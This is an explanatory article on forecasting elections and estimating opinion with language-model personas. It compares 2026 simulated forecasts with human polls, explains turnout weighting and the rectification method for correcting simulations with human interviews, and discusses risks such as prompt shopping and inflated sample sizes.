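Simulated election polls can be checked against an official vote count, whereas with opinion questions researchers have to decide whether the model or the human panel is closer to the truth. A forecast published in September can't have been adjusted to fit a November result, and the model can't have learned that result in training. Human pollsters also forecast the same races, so the model's error can be compared with what is normal that year.

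Elections are in one respect an easy test for simulated polls, because party predicts most votes and personas usually include party or a past vote. But a forecast also has to estimate who will vote, which a poll of all adults doesn't need to do.

### Adding the chance of voting

Suppose Wisconsin holds a referendum on the phone ban. The delivery driver votes in most elections, so he might have a 0.7 chance of taking part. The ballot doesn't offer "don't know", but he can leave the question blank. If he takes part, he might vote yes with probability 0.60, vote no with 0.35 and leave the question blank with 0.05. Multiplying these by 0.7 gives overall probabilities of 0.42 for yes, 0.245 for no and 0.035 for blank, with the remaining 0.30 for staying at home.

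If t is a persona's chance of voting, and y and n are its chances of yes and no if it votes, the result is

yes share = Σ (t × y) / Σ (t × (y + n)), summed over all personas.

The invented example below has 600 personas under 50, each with a 40 percent chance of voting yes, and 400 aged 50 or older, each with a 60 percent chance. Nobody leaves the question blank.

| Turnout assumption | Voters under 50 | Voters 50 and over | Yes share |
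|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of the young, 70% of the old | 210 | 280 | 51.4% |
| 60% of the young, 75% of the old | 360 | 300 | 49.1% |

The ban passes in the first case and fails in the second, although no persona's opinion has changed.

Turnout affects the simulated yes share only if it differs between groups, because multiplying every persona's chance of voting by the same number leaves the share unchanged. *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs*, for example, assumed a turnout of 55 percent in a British by-election in June 2026, which gave 42,000 simulated voters. That overall figure sets the number of ballots but doesn't change each candidate's share of them.

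Single-answer prompts predict turnout especially badly. In the first row of the table, a model that gave each persona's most likely behavior would predict that all the young personas stay home and all the old ones vote yes, for a yes share of 100 percent.

This may partly explain the errors in a forecast of the 2024 European Parliament elections. *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) made the forecast with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, using personas for 26,047 participants in a 2023 survey covering all 27 member states. Each prompt asked whether the person would vote and for which party, and requested only "No" or a party's name as the answer.

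According to von der Heyde (2025), the model predicted an average turnout of 83 percent in the 2024 European elections, while actual turnout averaged 49 percent. It picked the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and its average error in party shares ranged from 7 to 15 points. Results were worse when the personas included only demographic facts, and worse for Eastern European countries than for Western ones. LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) reports that the model also underestimated the far right in Germany. The model is old and the personas were a year out of date, so a forecast made today with answer probabilities should do better, though the 34-point error in turnout is a reason to check that step separately.

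Many people say they voted when they didn't, so a safer source for turnout is an older survey whose organizers have matched participants to official voting records, such as the Cooperative Election Study. The researcher can estimate each persona's chance of voting from those records and use the language model only to predict how the persona would vote. It is also worth running the forecast with turnout patterns from two or three past elections and publishing every result.

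### Fourteen Senate races

The best test of answer probabilities against a real vote is Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Morris, Leff and Enns adjusted a table of 21 million kinds of people to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. From this table they drew 1,000 personas in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, and OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave probabilities for each persona's vote.

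The forecasts were frozen five weeks before the 3 November 2026 election and compared with the polling averages from the day they were frozen. The errors below are on the margin, the gap between the two candidates. An 8-point error on the margin is about a 4-point error on each candidate's share, so these errors look larger than the errors per answer option in the opinion tests.

| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
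|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The one-race difference in winners means little. The errors are more informative, and they split into a lean that all the races share and a scatter around it:

(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (scatter)²

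The scatter is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulated polls and 5.1 points for the polling averages. So the simulation ranked the races almost as well as the polls did, and about two thirds of its extra squared error came from its larger Republican lean.

Personas adjusted to the 2024 electorate may explain part of that lean. Trump won in 2024 and Democrats won in a landslide in 2026, and a simulation tied to the earlier electorate will tend to miss such a large swing. The subgroup errors fit this explanation, since they were largest among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose personas give the model the least information. The simulated differences between groups were mostly in the same direction as those in a large survey of voters, but smaller.

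Because of the shared lean, the 14 races are closer to one test than to 14, and the errors were calculated from preliminary returns two days after the vote. Even so, the human polling averages, taken five weeks before the vote, were a fairly weak comparison. Such averages are free to look up, and final polls can be much closer to the result. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) scored five pollsters' last surveys in six toss-up Senate races. Average errors on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, which had polled only four of the six.

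Simulation could still help in races that nobody polls. Showing that it does would require comparing it with an equally cheap forecast, such as the state's last result adjusted for the national swing.

### "Polling Without People"

A second forecast for the same election missed in the opposite direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated one week of polling on the House of Representatives for a special issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics*. Their personas had invented biographies and memories of major events, and some also received news. The language model worked through turnout and candidate choice in stages based on research into how people answer surveys. A statistical model then estimated how votes vary by type of person and place, and combined the estimates for each district according to how many people of each type live there.

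Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues treated the gap as a sign of the leftward bias that language models often show. But Democrats won the national House vote by 14.1 points, according to the count in Political Wire's *A Landslide by Any Measure* (2026), so the simulation overstated their lead by 4.6 points and the polling average understated it by 5.4.

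A forecast that runs 10 points to the left of the polls will beat them only when they understate Democrats by more than 5 points, which they usually don't, so this result is weak evidence for the simulation. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff, who says Trump did about three points better than the polls in both 2016 and 2024. With a miss like that in 2026, the simulation would have been 13 points off. Jonaitis and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial and don't claim to have established that the method predicts well.

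One of the two forecasts was too Republican and the other too Democratic for the same election, so it is hard to correct simulated elections by subtracting a standard lean.

Some human polls did better than both. Verasight reports that the final national polls using its panel came within about 2 points of the House vote. Forecasters who based their forecasts on polls also got both chambers right. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that his model's final odds were 98 percent for a Democratic House and 79 percent for a Democratic Senate. No simulated forecast of the midterms appears to have matched the best human polls.

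Companies that sell simulated polls have little public record of predicting elections. Futurism notes that Aaru's simulation wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024. Whether a method picks the right winner in one close race is weak evidence of its accuracy.

A forecast made with a language model may also owe its accuracy to human polls. Two weeks before the midterms, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, asked ten chatbots directly, without personas, to predict the results. When they could read polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate, which the Democrats won 56 to 44. Anyone judging a vendor's successful forecast should therefore ask whether it used polls and how its accuracy compares with that of the polls themselves.

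### Elections already in the training data

Most simulations of elections are about past ones, and many of them appear very accurate. But a model trained after 2020 has learned from text that includes that year's results by county, surveys of how each age group and race voted, and thousands of articles explaining the outcome. It can give the right probability for how a 47-year-old independent in rural Wisconsin voted in 2020 even if it can't estimate how he would vote in the next election.

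In Argyle and colleagues' study, GPT-3's largest error was for 2020, the only one of the three elections held after the model's training text ended. This may be a sign of the problem, but 2020 may simply have been harder to predict, and three elections are too few to tell.

Researchers can also adjust a method, knowingly or not, until it reproduces a result they know. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024), changing only the prompt design cut the error on the 2024 presidential vote from about 21 points to 3.5. Before the election, a pollster would have had to choose a prompt without knowing which would give the smaller error. According to the paper, the method's success on the 2020 election may come from the model having memorized the results.

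The same doubt applies to other good results. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech election with errors similar to those of late pre-election polls. It also tested the model for prior knowledge, which is good practice, but a model that can't state a result may still have learned from commentary on it. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* matched the accuracy of polling aggregators for the 2020 US election. Its method started from real people's social media accounts, so it is also weaker evidence about invented voters.

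*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) avoids some of this by leaving out every election before 2024. But its benchmark is unrepresentative, as the 2020 ANES sample was before weighting. Of the 2,882 survey participants with complete records, 1,532 had voted for Harris and 1,289 for Trump. That is a Harris lead of 8 points in an election that Trump won by about 1.5.

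### Referendums

A referendum is the closest real vote to a yes/no poll question. It is probably harder to simulate than a Senate race because the ballot shows no party and many voters don't think about the subject until the campaign starts. In Verasight's June test of opinion questions, the error was 1.8 points on the vote for Congress and 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC. The error for a referendum on a familiar partisan issue might be near 1.8 points, and the error for one on a school bond could well exceed 8.8.

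Nobody appears to have published a persona-based forecast of a referendum and compared it with the actual result. The closest work is on Switzerland, which holds national votes several times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked language models the questions from Swiss votes, without personas, and recorded whether the models themselves answered yes or no. It therefore measured the models' leanings rather than their ability to predict voters, but it found practical problems that could also affect a simulated referendum.

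Some models often refused to answer, and the refusal rate depended on the prompt's language and how much background it gave. Google's Gemini refused 98 percent of the questions in German with little context, and 13 percent with full context. If a simulated poll lost replies this way, most of the missing ballots could come from one language group.

Just asking the models in French did not simulate French-speaking Swiss voters. The differences between the models' German and French answers were not positively correlated with the real differences between German- and French-speaking cantons (the correlation was −0.23). However, with only 48 cases, the comparison would have missed a modest real relationship almost half the time.

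American ballot measures would allow a much better test. States vote on well over a hundred in a typical even-numbered year, on subjects from taxes to abortion, so a national swing is less likely to push all the errors in the same direction than in Senate races. A researcher could publish a simulated yes share for every measure in September, then compare the errors in November with those of a simple rule, such as predicting the average yes share of past measures on the same subject.

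## Checking and correcting a simulated poll with human answers

Opinion questions have no official count, so a pollster has to ask people to measure a simulated poll's error. Answers to past questions show how large the model's errors usually are. The pollster can also use answers to the new question to correct the simulated topline, a method called rectification.

### Putting the same question to people

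The human panel has to match the simulation's question wording, answer options, population and dates, and the pollster should apply the panel's survey weights. Otherwise a 5-point gap between the two may come from, for example, a real change of opinion between March and October.

One question is a poor test of a simulated poll because errors vary so much between questions. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, 16 models estimated the results of about 1,400 survey questions. Among the older questions, the tenth with the largest errors accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A pollster who checks five randomly chosen questions has a 59 percent chance of missing that tenth entirely. With 30 questions, the chance falls to 4 percent.

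Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a way to choose which questions to ask people. The pollster lists every question the simulation is supposed to answer and asks people a random selection of them. The average error on that selection is then an unbiased estimate of the average error on the whole list, even if the model has memorized some of the answers. A prompt chosen because it did best on certain questions will seem more accurate on them than it is overall, so the pollster should choose the prompt with one part of the selection and measure the error on the rest.

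### Counting errors in people

An average error in points means little without something to compare it with. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* converts it into a number of interviews. By its definition, a simulation is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of r randomly chosen people:

r = V / G

For each question, V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the answer options, where p is the real share, and G is the sum of the squared gaps between the simulated and real shares. The calculation averages V and G over many questions, then divides the average V by the average G. Suppose the real shares are 50 percent yes, 40 percent no and 10 percent don't know, and the simulated shares are 58, 36 and 6 percent. Then V is 0.58 and G is 0.0096, so if all questions were like this one, the simulation would be about as accurate as a random sample of 60 people.

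On 961 older questions, the 16 models' estimates were as accurate as samples of 6 to 23 respondents. On 246 questions from a weekly US poll in October and November 2026, the best of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on questions that the poll repeated and 28 on questions it asked only once. For a question that divides people 60 to 40, that is a typical error of about 6 points if the question was repeated and 9 points if it was new.

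These figures come from asking the models about the population directly, without personas. Averaging the answers of 16 personas per question made one of three models slightly more accurate and the other two less accurate.

Other researchers use similar phrases for different quantities. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calculates how many people's data a statistical model would need to predict individuals as well as the language model does. The number ranged from about 20 people for hourly wages to 600 for homeownership. If a vendor advertises such a number, a pollster should ask which definition it uses.

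### Questions the model may have seen

As with past elections, a model can do well on an old survey because the results were in its training text. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, which researchers often cite, but 13 to 79 on each of six other survey programs. Memorized results probably explain much of the difference, though the General Social Survey questions may also have been easier.

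Testing a simulated poll on questions that pollsters asked after the model's training data ended, with web search turned off, keeps the model from drawing on published results. Few researchers do this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, in which only one tested the models on material they could not have seen.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* includes 250 such questions from nine pollsters. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on them, more than on the older questions. This higher value doesn't rule out memorization in the older results, because most of the new questions came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate.

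A recent question is not necessarily new to the model. Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week, so a model trained on data up to June can predict the October figure fairly well. This is probably why the repeated questions were so much easier to predict than the others. For a poll on a new subject, the figure of 28 respondents is a better guide than the figure of 75.

### Simple rivals

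A simulation should also beat estimates that need no model at all. The table gives the worth of several, in respondents.

| Source of the estimate | 961 older questions | New polls |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share for every option | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8.1 | 13.4 |
| Real answer to the same question from another population | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Best language model | 23.2 | 49.1 |

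The second and third rows cover only the new questions that had such data (101 and 24 of the 250). On the older questions, using another population's answer beat all five open models.

An earlier poll on the same question, where one exists, is the strongest alternative to a simulation. For 44 questions that the weekly poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as polling 286 people, while the models' estimates were as informative as polling 18 to 86. Adding a model's estimate to the earlier result improved it by 1 percent at most. A pollster who has last month's result therefore has little use for a simulation, unless something has since changed people's minds.

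A model's estimate for a group should be compared with the result for the whole population. Across twenty demographic and political groups, using the overall result for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members of the group, and the best model was as accurate as polling 27. But for broad groups such as men and women, the overall result was far more accurate than the model, equivalent to polling 179 members rather than 34.

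When the simulation uses personas, the list should also include a direct population query, which often did better than the panels in Doudkin's tests. If the pollster has individual survey records, the list should include a conventional statistical model as well. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of synthetic respondents on psychological questionnaires, the best of 37 language models only matched such a model.

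### Errors by group and for don't know

Errors in different groups can cancel, as they did in Verasight's first test, so the pollster has to check the groups as well as the topline.

A wrong mix of personas can also hide wrong answers. In an example from Hou and Wang, the real topline is 50 percent, and the simulation gives 52 percent because it has too many personas from the less favorable group. Correcting the mix raises the simulated topline to 60 percent. The model had overstated support by 10 points in both groups, and the wrong mix hid 8 points of that error. The pollster should therefore correct the mix before judging the topline.

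Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, propose a test that measures the slope of people's real answers against their simulated ones within each group that matters to the decision. A slope of 1 means that people whose simulated probability of yes is 10 points higher are 10 points more likely to say yes. A slope between 0.5 and 1.5 passes. A model that overstates support by 8 points for everyone in a group still has a slope of 1, so a pollster also needs to compare the group's simulated and real averages.

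Checking or correcting the simulated result for a group requires enough human interviews in that group. With 60 interviews, the human result has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a 10-point error by the model could go unnoticed.

The pollster should check the share of "don't know" answers separately from the balance between yes and no, since a simulation can get that balance right and still leave out nearly all the "don't know" answers.

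### A pass mark set in advance

The pollster should write down the largest acceptable error before seeing any results, because a disappointing error is easy to excuse afterwards. The limit depends on how the results will be used. A campaign choosing among wordings only needs the simulation to rank them correctly. For a published topline, a reasonable limit is the typical error of a new poll of 1,000 people, about 1.6 points on an evenly split question.

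Hou and Wang recommend an equivalence test for comparing the simulation with a human panel. The pollster sets a tolerance, say 4 points, and calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two. The simulation passes only if the whole interval lies within 4 points of zero. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small panel rarely reveals one.

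No simulation, however accurate, could pass this test with 200 interviews, because the interval extends nearly 6 points either way. With 1,000 interviews it extends 2.6 points, and the simulation passes if it is within 1.4 points of the panel. But a pollster who has 1,000 interviews on a question has little need to simulate the answers. A pass mark is more useful for the average error over dozens of past questions.

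Tigre and Souto use their checks to decide whether to trust a simulation, correct it or abandon it. Checks that involve no interviews, such as whether several models rank the groups in the same order, can lead them to abandon a simulation but never to trust it. This is sensible because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Hullman and colleagues doubt that passing such tests ever justifies replacing people. They argue that substitution is safe only if the test questions were not in the training data and the model's errors are unrelated to anything the researcher wants to estimate. The second condition is much harder to establish. For instance, errors that cancel out in the overall result still distort the gap between two groups. Ruling out all such errors requires the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

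Polls of people also depend on an untestable assumption about those who don't answer, but they have a much longer record of being checked against election results than simulated polls do. Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploratory work, where a human study follows. For estimates meant to stand on their own, they prefer to combine the simulation with human answers.

### Rectification step by step

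Suppose the pollster has 10,000 personas that match the adults of Wisconsin, and also interviews 200 randomly selected adults.

1. Get the probability of yes for each of the 10,000 personas and average them. The result is 0.58.
2. Ask the 200 people the question. 98 of them say yes, a share of 0.49.
3. Write a persona for each of the 200 from their own age, party and other traits, send the same request to the model and average the probabilities. The result is 0.57.
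4. Subtract the simulated figure for these 200 people from the real one: 0.49 − 0.57 = −0.08.
5. Add this gap to the simulated figure for everyone: 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50.

The corrected estimate of the yes share is 50 percent. The pollster can correct the no and don't know shares the same way, and the three corrected shares will still sum to 100 percent.

Rearranging the sum makes the model's contribution clearer:

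corrected share = real share among the interviewed + (simulated share for everyone − simulated share for the interviewed)

That is 0.49 + (0.58 − 0.57), again 0.50. The model predicts that the 200 people are 1 point less favorable to a ban than the state as a whole, so the human result goes up by 1 point. If the model overestimated support by another 10 points, it would give 0.68 and 0.67, and the corrected estimate would be the same. An error that shifts both predictions equally cancels out, so the model only adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the state.

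The machine-learning researcher Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. But *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that for a population average it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used since the 1970s.

### What the correction gains

The method helps if the gaps between people's answers and the model's probabilities of yes vary less than the answers do. If yes counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the answers of the 200 people have a variance of 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. A gap is the answer minus the probability, so someone with a probability of 0.7 has a gap of 0.3 after a yes and −0.7 after a no. If the gaps have a variance of 0.20, the 200 interviews are as precise as 200 × 0.25 / 0.20, or 250, interviews without the model.

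Replacing each probability with a drawn ballot adds a variance of about 0.20 here from the randomness of the draw. This doubles the gap's variance to 0.40, and the human sample would be more precise on its own than the corrected estimate. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) likewise counts any randomness in the model's answers as part of the variance.

| What the pollster combines with 200 interviews | Variance | Typical error | Interviews it is worth |
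|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Probabilities | 0.20 | 3.2 points | 250 |
| Drawn ballots | 0.40 | 4.5 points | 125 |
| Drawn ballots with a weight of 0.2 | 0.24 | 3.5 points | 208 |

The last row shows a weighted version that avoids the loss. The pollster multiplies the bracket in the formula above by a weight, λ (lambda). A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The best weight, when there are many personas, is

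λ = covariance of the real and simulated answers / variance of the simulated answers

In this example the covariance is 0.05. Dividing it by the variance of the probabilities, 0.05, gives a weight of 1, and dividing it by the variance of the ballots, 0.25, gives a weight of 0.2. The pollster estimates the covariance and the variance from the interviews, so with a small sample and a weak model even the weighted version can lose a little precision.

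The large set of personas must also be big enough for the correction to help. With only 200 personas, the full correction would gain nothing, because the uncertainty in the simulated average would cancel the whole advantage. Hou and Wang point out that querying the model repeatedly about the same personas doesn't help, since only new personas add information about the population.

Expecting 200 interviews to be worth 250 is optimistic for most questions, because the model's probabilities would have to explain a fifth of the variation in people's answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, with more than three million census records as the population. The best language models were worth under 3 percent more interviews on average, which would make 200 interviews worth about 205. Conventional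 statistical models, trained on the same surveys' data, were worth about 7 to 12 percent more.

The test held the language models back because census records don't include party or ideology, and because the models gave single answers instead of probabilities. The models do have the advantage of needing no earlier answers to the question. For people's ratings of their own health, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents.

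Hullman and colleagues cite similar gains from a study of moral dilemmas, where 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions alone. They ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's errors reliably would be just as happy using only those answers, and for many polls the answer is probably yes.

### Training the model or correcting it

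Human answers can also be used to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples from the survey. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide a limited number of answers between training and correction. They used a US diet survey and two questions from Pew's panel, about living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated the answers in four ways with four small models and used 100 people's answers for the correction. The table gives the average error of the estimated mean, as a percentage of the true mean.

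| How the model simulated the answers | No correction | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Trained on thousands of other Pew questions | 86.2 | 19.1 | 3.5 |
| Prompted with demographics | 55.6 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Prompted with a persona from past answers | 50.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 |

Without correction, all four did worse than a crude baseline that reused people's answers from the previous day for the diet questions and picked options at random for the Pew questions. The baseline's average error was 24 percent.

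The full correction removed most of the error but made the estimates much less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone. The models had given one randomly drawn answer per person, much like the drawn ballots in the earlier example. The weighted correction raised precision by 1 to 7 percent on average, and by 14 percent at most.

The errors in the last column are low more because of the 100 people than because of the models. The average weights were 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain human averages, which have no systematic error in a random sample.

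Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers to the diet survey between training the model and correcting its estimates, and varied the split. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model makes smaller errors on its training examples than on other people. The error was lowest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. It averaged about 1.2 percent when a fifth or less of the answers went to training, and 3.0 percent when three fifths or more did. More training improved precision, but only by about 1 percent. For a single topline, most of the human answers should go to correction. Training makes more sense when the researcher needs the simulated answers themselves, for example to ask follow-up questions.

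### Groups and people who don't answer

Correcting a simulated poll's overall result can make the figure for a particular group less accurate. On the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues shifted all of a trained model's answers by the amount that corrected the overall average. This reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked, including men (from 13.9 to 8.7 percent). The error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent because the model had already been fairly accurate about them.

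Shifting a group's estimate by the error in the topline still helps on average, since a model's errors for a group usually resemble its errors for everyone. If the simulated share is 66 percent for older people and 58 percent overall, and the corrected topline is 50 percent, subtracting the 8-point error gives 58 percent for older people. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, this subtraction made Claude Fable 5.2's estimate for a group worth as much as asking 116 of its members, up from 27. Putting the real overall result in the prompt and asking for the group's shares raised that number to 163. A pollster who needs breakdowns should get the topline right first, then interview extra people in the groups that matter most.

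Rectification assumes the people interviewed are a fair sample of the public, so it can't correct for a biased one. If half of the public wants a phone ban, but supporters are twice as likely as everyone else to answer the survey, about 67 percent of respondents will say yes. The correction will then move the simulated yes share to about 67 percent too.

In Tigre and Souto's simulations, their correction had little bias when the chance of responding depended only on recorded traits, such as age, but when it depended on the answer itself, their 95 percent confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Their method also needs a list of everyone the pollster invited, including those who never replied, which buyers of an opt-in sample don't have. Wei and Zhu also warn about nonresponse and say that corrections from very small samples or groups can be unstable.

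### Using the model's past record

A second way of combining the two sources treats the simulation as a fixed number of extra respondents:

combined share = (n × real share + r × simulated share) / (n + r)

If 200 interviews give 49 percent and a simulation worth 28 respondents gives 58 percent, the combined estimate is 50.1 percent. Over many questions like those used to calculate the 28, such estimates are as accurate as 228 interviews. The method needs no personas for the people interviewed, and it helps most when interviews are few. In one test, adding an ensemble of models made 20 interviews as accurate as 43, and 100 as accurate as 123. But the method depends on the model's record on other questions. If the simulation is 30 points off this time, it moves the combined estimate almost 4 points in the wrong direction, whereas rectification would remove the error if it affected everyone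 equally.

When a human estimate is averaged with a simulated one, the simulation's weight has to reflect its bias as well as its random error. Hou and Wang give the example of a human estimate with a typical error of 5 points and a simulated one with a random error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points. Weighting by random error alone would give the simulation 96 percent of the weight. The right weight, which also accounts for the bias, is about 20 percent.

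When a poll has several questions, the pollster must also decide how to divide the interviews among them. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compared two ways of allocating an average of 50 interviews per question. Putting every question to 50 people and combining the results with Claude Fable 5.2's estimates was worth 81 respondents. Putting half the questions to 100 people and having the model estimate the other half from those answers was worth 72.

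Human interviews need not be divided equally among the questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows that the usefulness of another interview depends on the variance of the gap between real and simulated answers, and describes how to predict that variance for new questions from past surveys. Under the standard rule for dividing a sample, the number of interviews for each question should be proportional to the square root of this variance, so a question with a variance of 0.20 gets twice as many as one with 0.05.

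## Risks in using and publishing simulated polls

Even a carefully corrected simulation can mislead people who see only the published result. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". The finding came from Aaru, a start-up that sells simulated polls, and Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* notes that the "people" were language models. Readers could have discovered this by following the links in the story, as Weatherby and Recht's *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* points out, but few people check the source of an unsurprising result. Axios later added an editor's note calling Aaru "an AI simulation research firm", according to Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*

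Samples that mix real and simulated respondents are harder to spot. Silver Bulletin reports that, around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" an online sample of 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents, making 23 percent of the sample artificial. If the agents' yes share were 20 points away from the public's, the combined yes share would be off by nearly 5 points.

Counting agents as people also makes a poll look more precise. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 5.1 points for 373 people and 4.4 points for 487, even though the institute interviewed no additional people.

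The false sample size can distort polling averages. Suppose two polls of 1,000 people each show 48 percent support for the phone ban, and a simulation with 10,000 ballots shows 56 percent. An aggregator who weights by sample size would report nearly 55 percent. If the simulation counted as 28 respondents, the last section's figure for new questions, the average would be 48.1 percent. The aggregator 50+1 doesn't collect synthetic polls. It argues that averaging works because different pollsters make partly different mistakes, and that synthetic results don't have the same kind of error.

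### Trying prompts until the result suits

A campaign that dislikes a simulated result can change the prompt and run it again within minutes. Suppose a group that supports the phone ban tries six wordings on each of four models. The 24 results average 50 percent support and typically differ from that average by 4 points. The most favorable will be about 58 percent, and the group can publish it without making up any numbers. With human polls of 1,000 people each, the most favorable of 24 would be only about 3 points too high, and the group would have to pay for 24,000 interviews.

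Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, call this "results shopping". They expect it inside political parties, where factions compete for authority, and cite the British Labour Party's experience with human focus groups, whose findings people can use selectively or leak to steer internal debates. No published case of a party doing this with simulations has come to light, but outsiders could rarely detect one. Verian complains that researchers seldom document how much each prompt or setting changes the result, so readers can't tell whether they chose it for a reason or by trial and error.

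As with random seeds, the remedy is to fix the setup in advance and publish every topline. Novelli and colleagues also recommend that the team commissioning a simulation not interpret it, that someone in the party have the power to demand another simulation or a human focus group, and that outsiders audit high-stakes uses.

### Views that drop out of a decision

Simulations tend to make larger errors about minorities, and those errors matter more when an official bases a decision on the result. For example, some children with diabetes read their glucose levels from a phone, so their parents may have strong reasons to oppose a classroom phone ban. A persona that lists only age, region and party doesn't include this. A simulated poll could show broad support for a ban with no exemptions, and no parent would have had the chance to object.

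Simulated discussions aren't a reliable substitute for real ones. Novelli and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which AI participants in a focus group often gave generalized or stereotypical views. They repeated themselves across sessions and soon ran out of new ideas. In another 2024 study, by Taubenfeld and colleagues, agents assigned to opposing political camps drifted toward the model's default norms. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli says that the outliers whom language models reproduce badly often change other people's minds.

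### Consulting a simulation in place of citizens

In 2024, the co-founder of Aaru, which sells simulated polls, said that political campaigns and think tanks had already hired the company, according to Semafor's *AI startup Aaru uses chatbots instead of humans for political polls*. A government could go further and simulate a public consultation.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this on a 2017 consultation in which South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built agents from the real participants' survey records, gave the agents the information summaries and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The table shows the share who favored resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

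| Stage | Real panel | Six simulated versions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29–89% |
| After the summaries | 59% | 34–63% |
| After three rounds of debate | 59% | 31–49% |

All six simulated debates ended with a majority for halting construction. The real panel favored resuming it, and the government resumed it. The debates also made the six versions' results much more similar, so an official who took agreement between them as a sign of accuracy would have been more confident in the wrong answer. Letting the agents debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one speak alone.

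A more favorable result comes from *Augur* (2026), a tool for rehearsing public reactions to a policy or product before its release. Its developers compared simulated reactions with real ones in 16 cases and concluded that the simulated reactions were a faithful proxy for the substance of the real ones. But all four judges were language models, which may share the simulation's blind spots. The AAPOR task force (Rothschild and colleagues) advises researchers not to rely solely on language models to evaluate their output.

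Habitual use could also erode strategists' skill at interpreting real voters, a harm that no single accuracy test would reveal. Novelli and colleagues argue that strategists under electoral pressure will choose an answer that takes hours over one that takes weeks, and so lose the continual practice needed to recognize polite agreement or a silence that matters. They concede that people have raised similar worries about calculators, often needlessly, and that a party with no tradition of qualitative research may gain from having any evidence at all. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure any loss of skill in parties.

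### Published simulations and the opinions they describe

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that politicians might learn what "the public" thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, which would put "artificiality" at the core of public debate. Nobody appears to have measured whether simulated polls have this effect.

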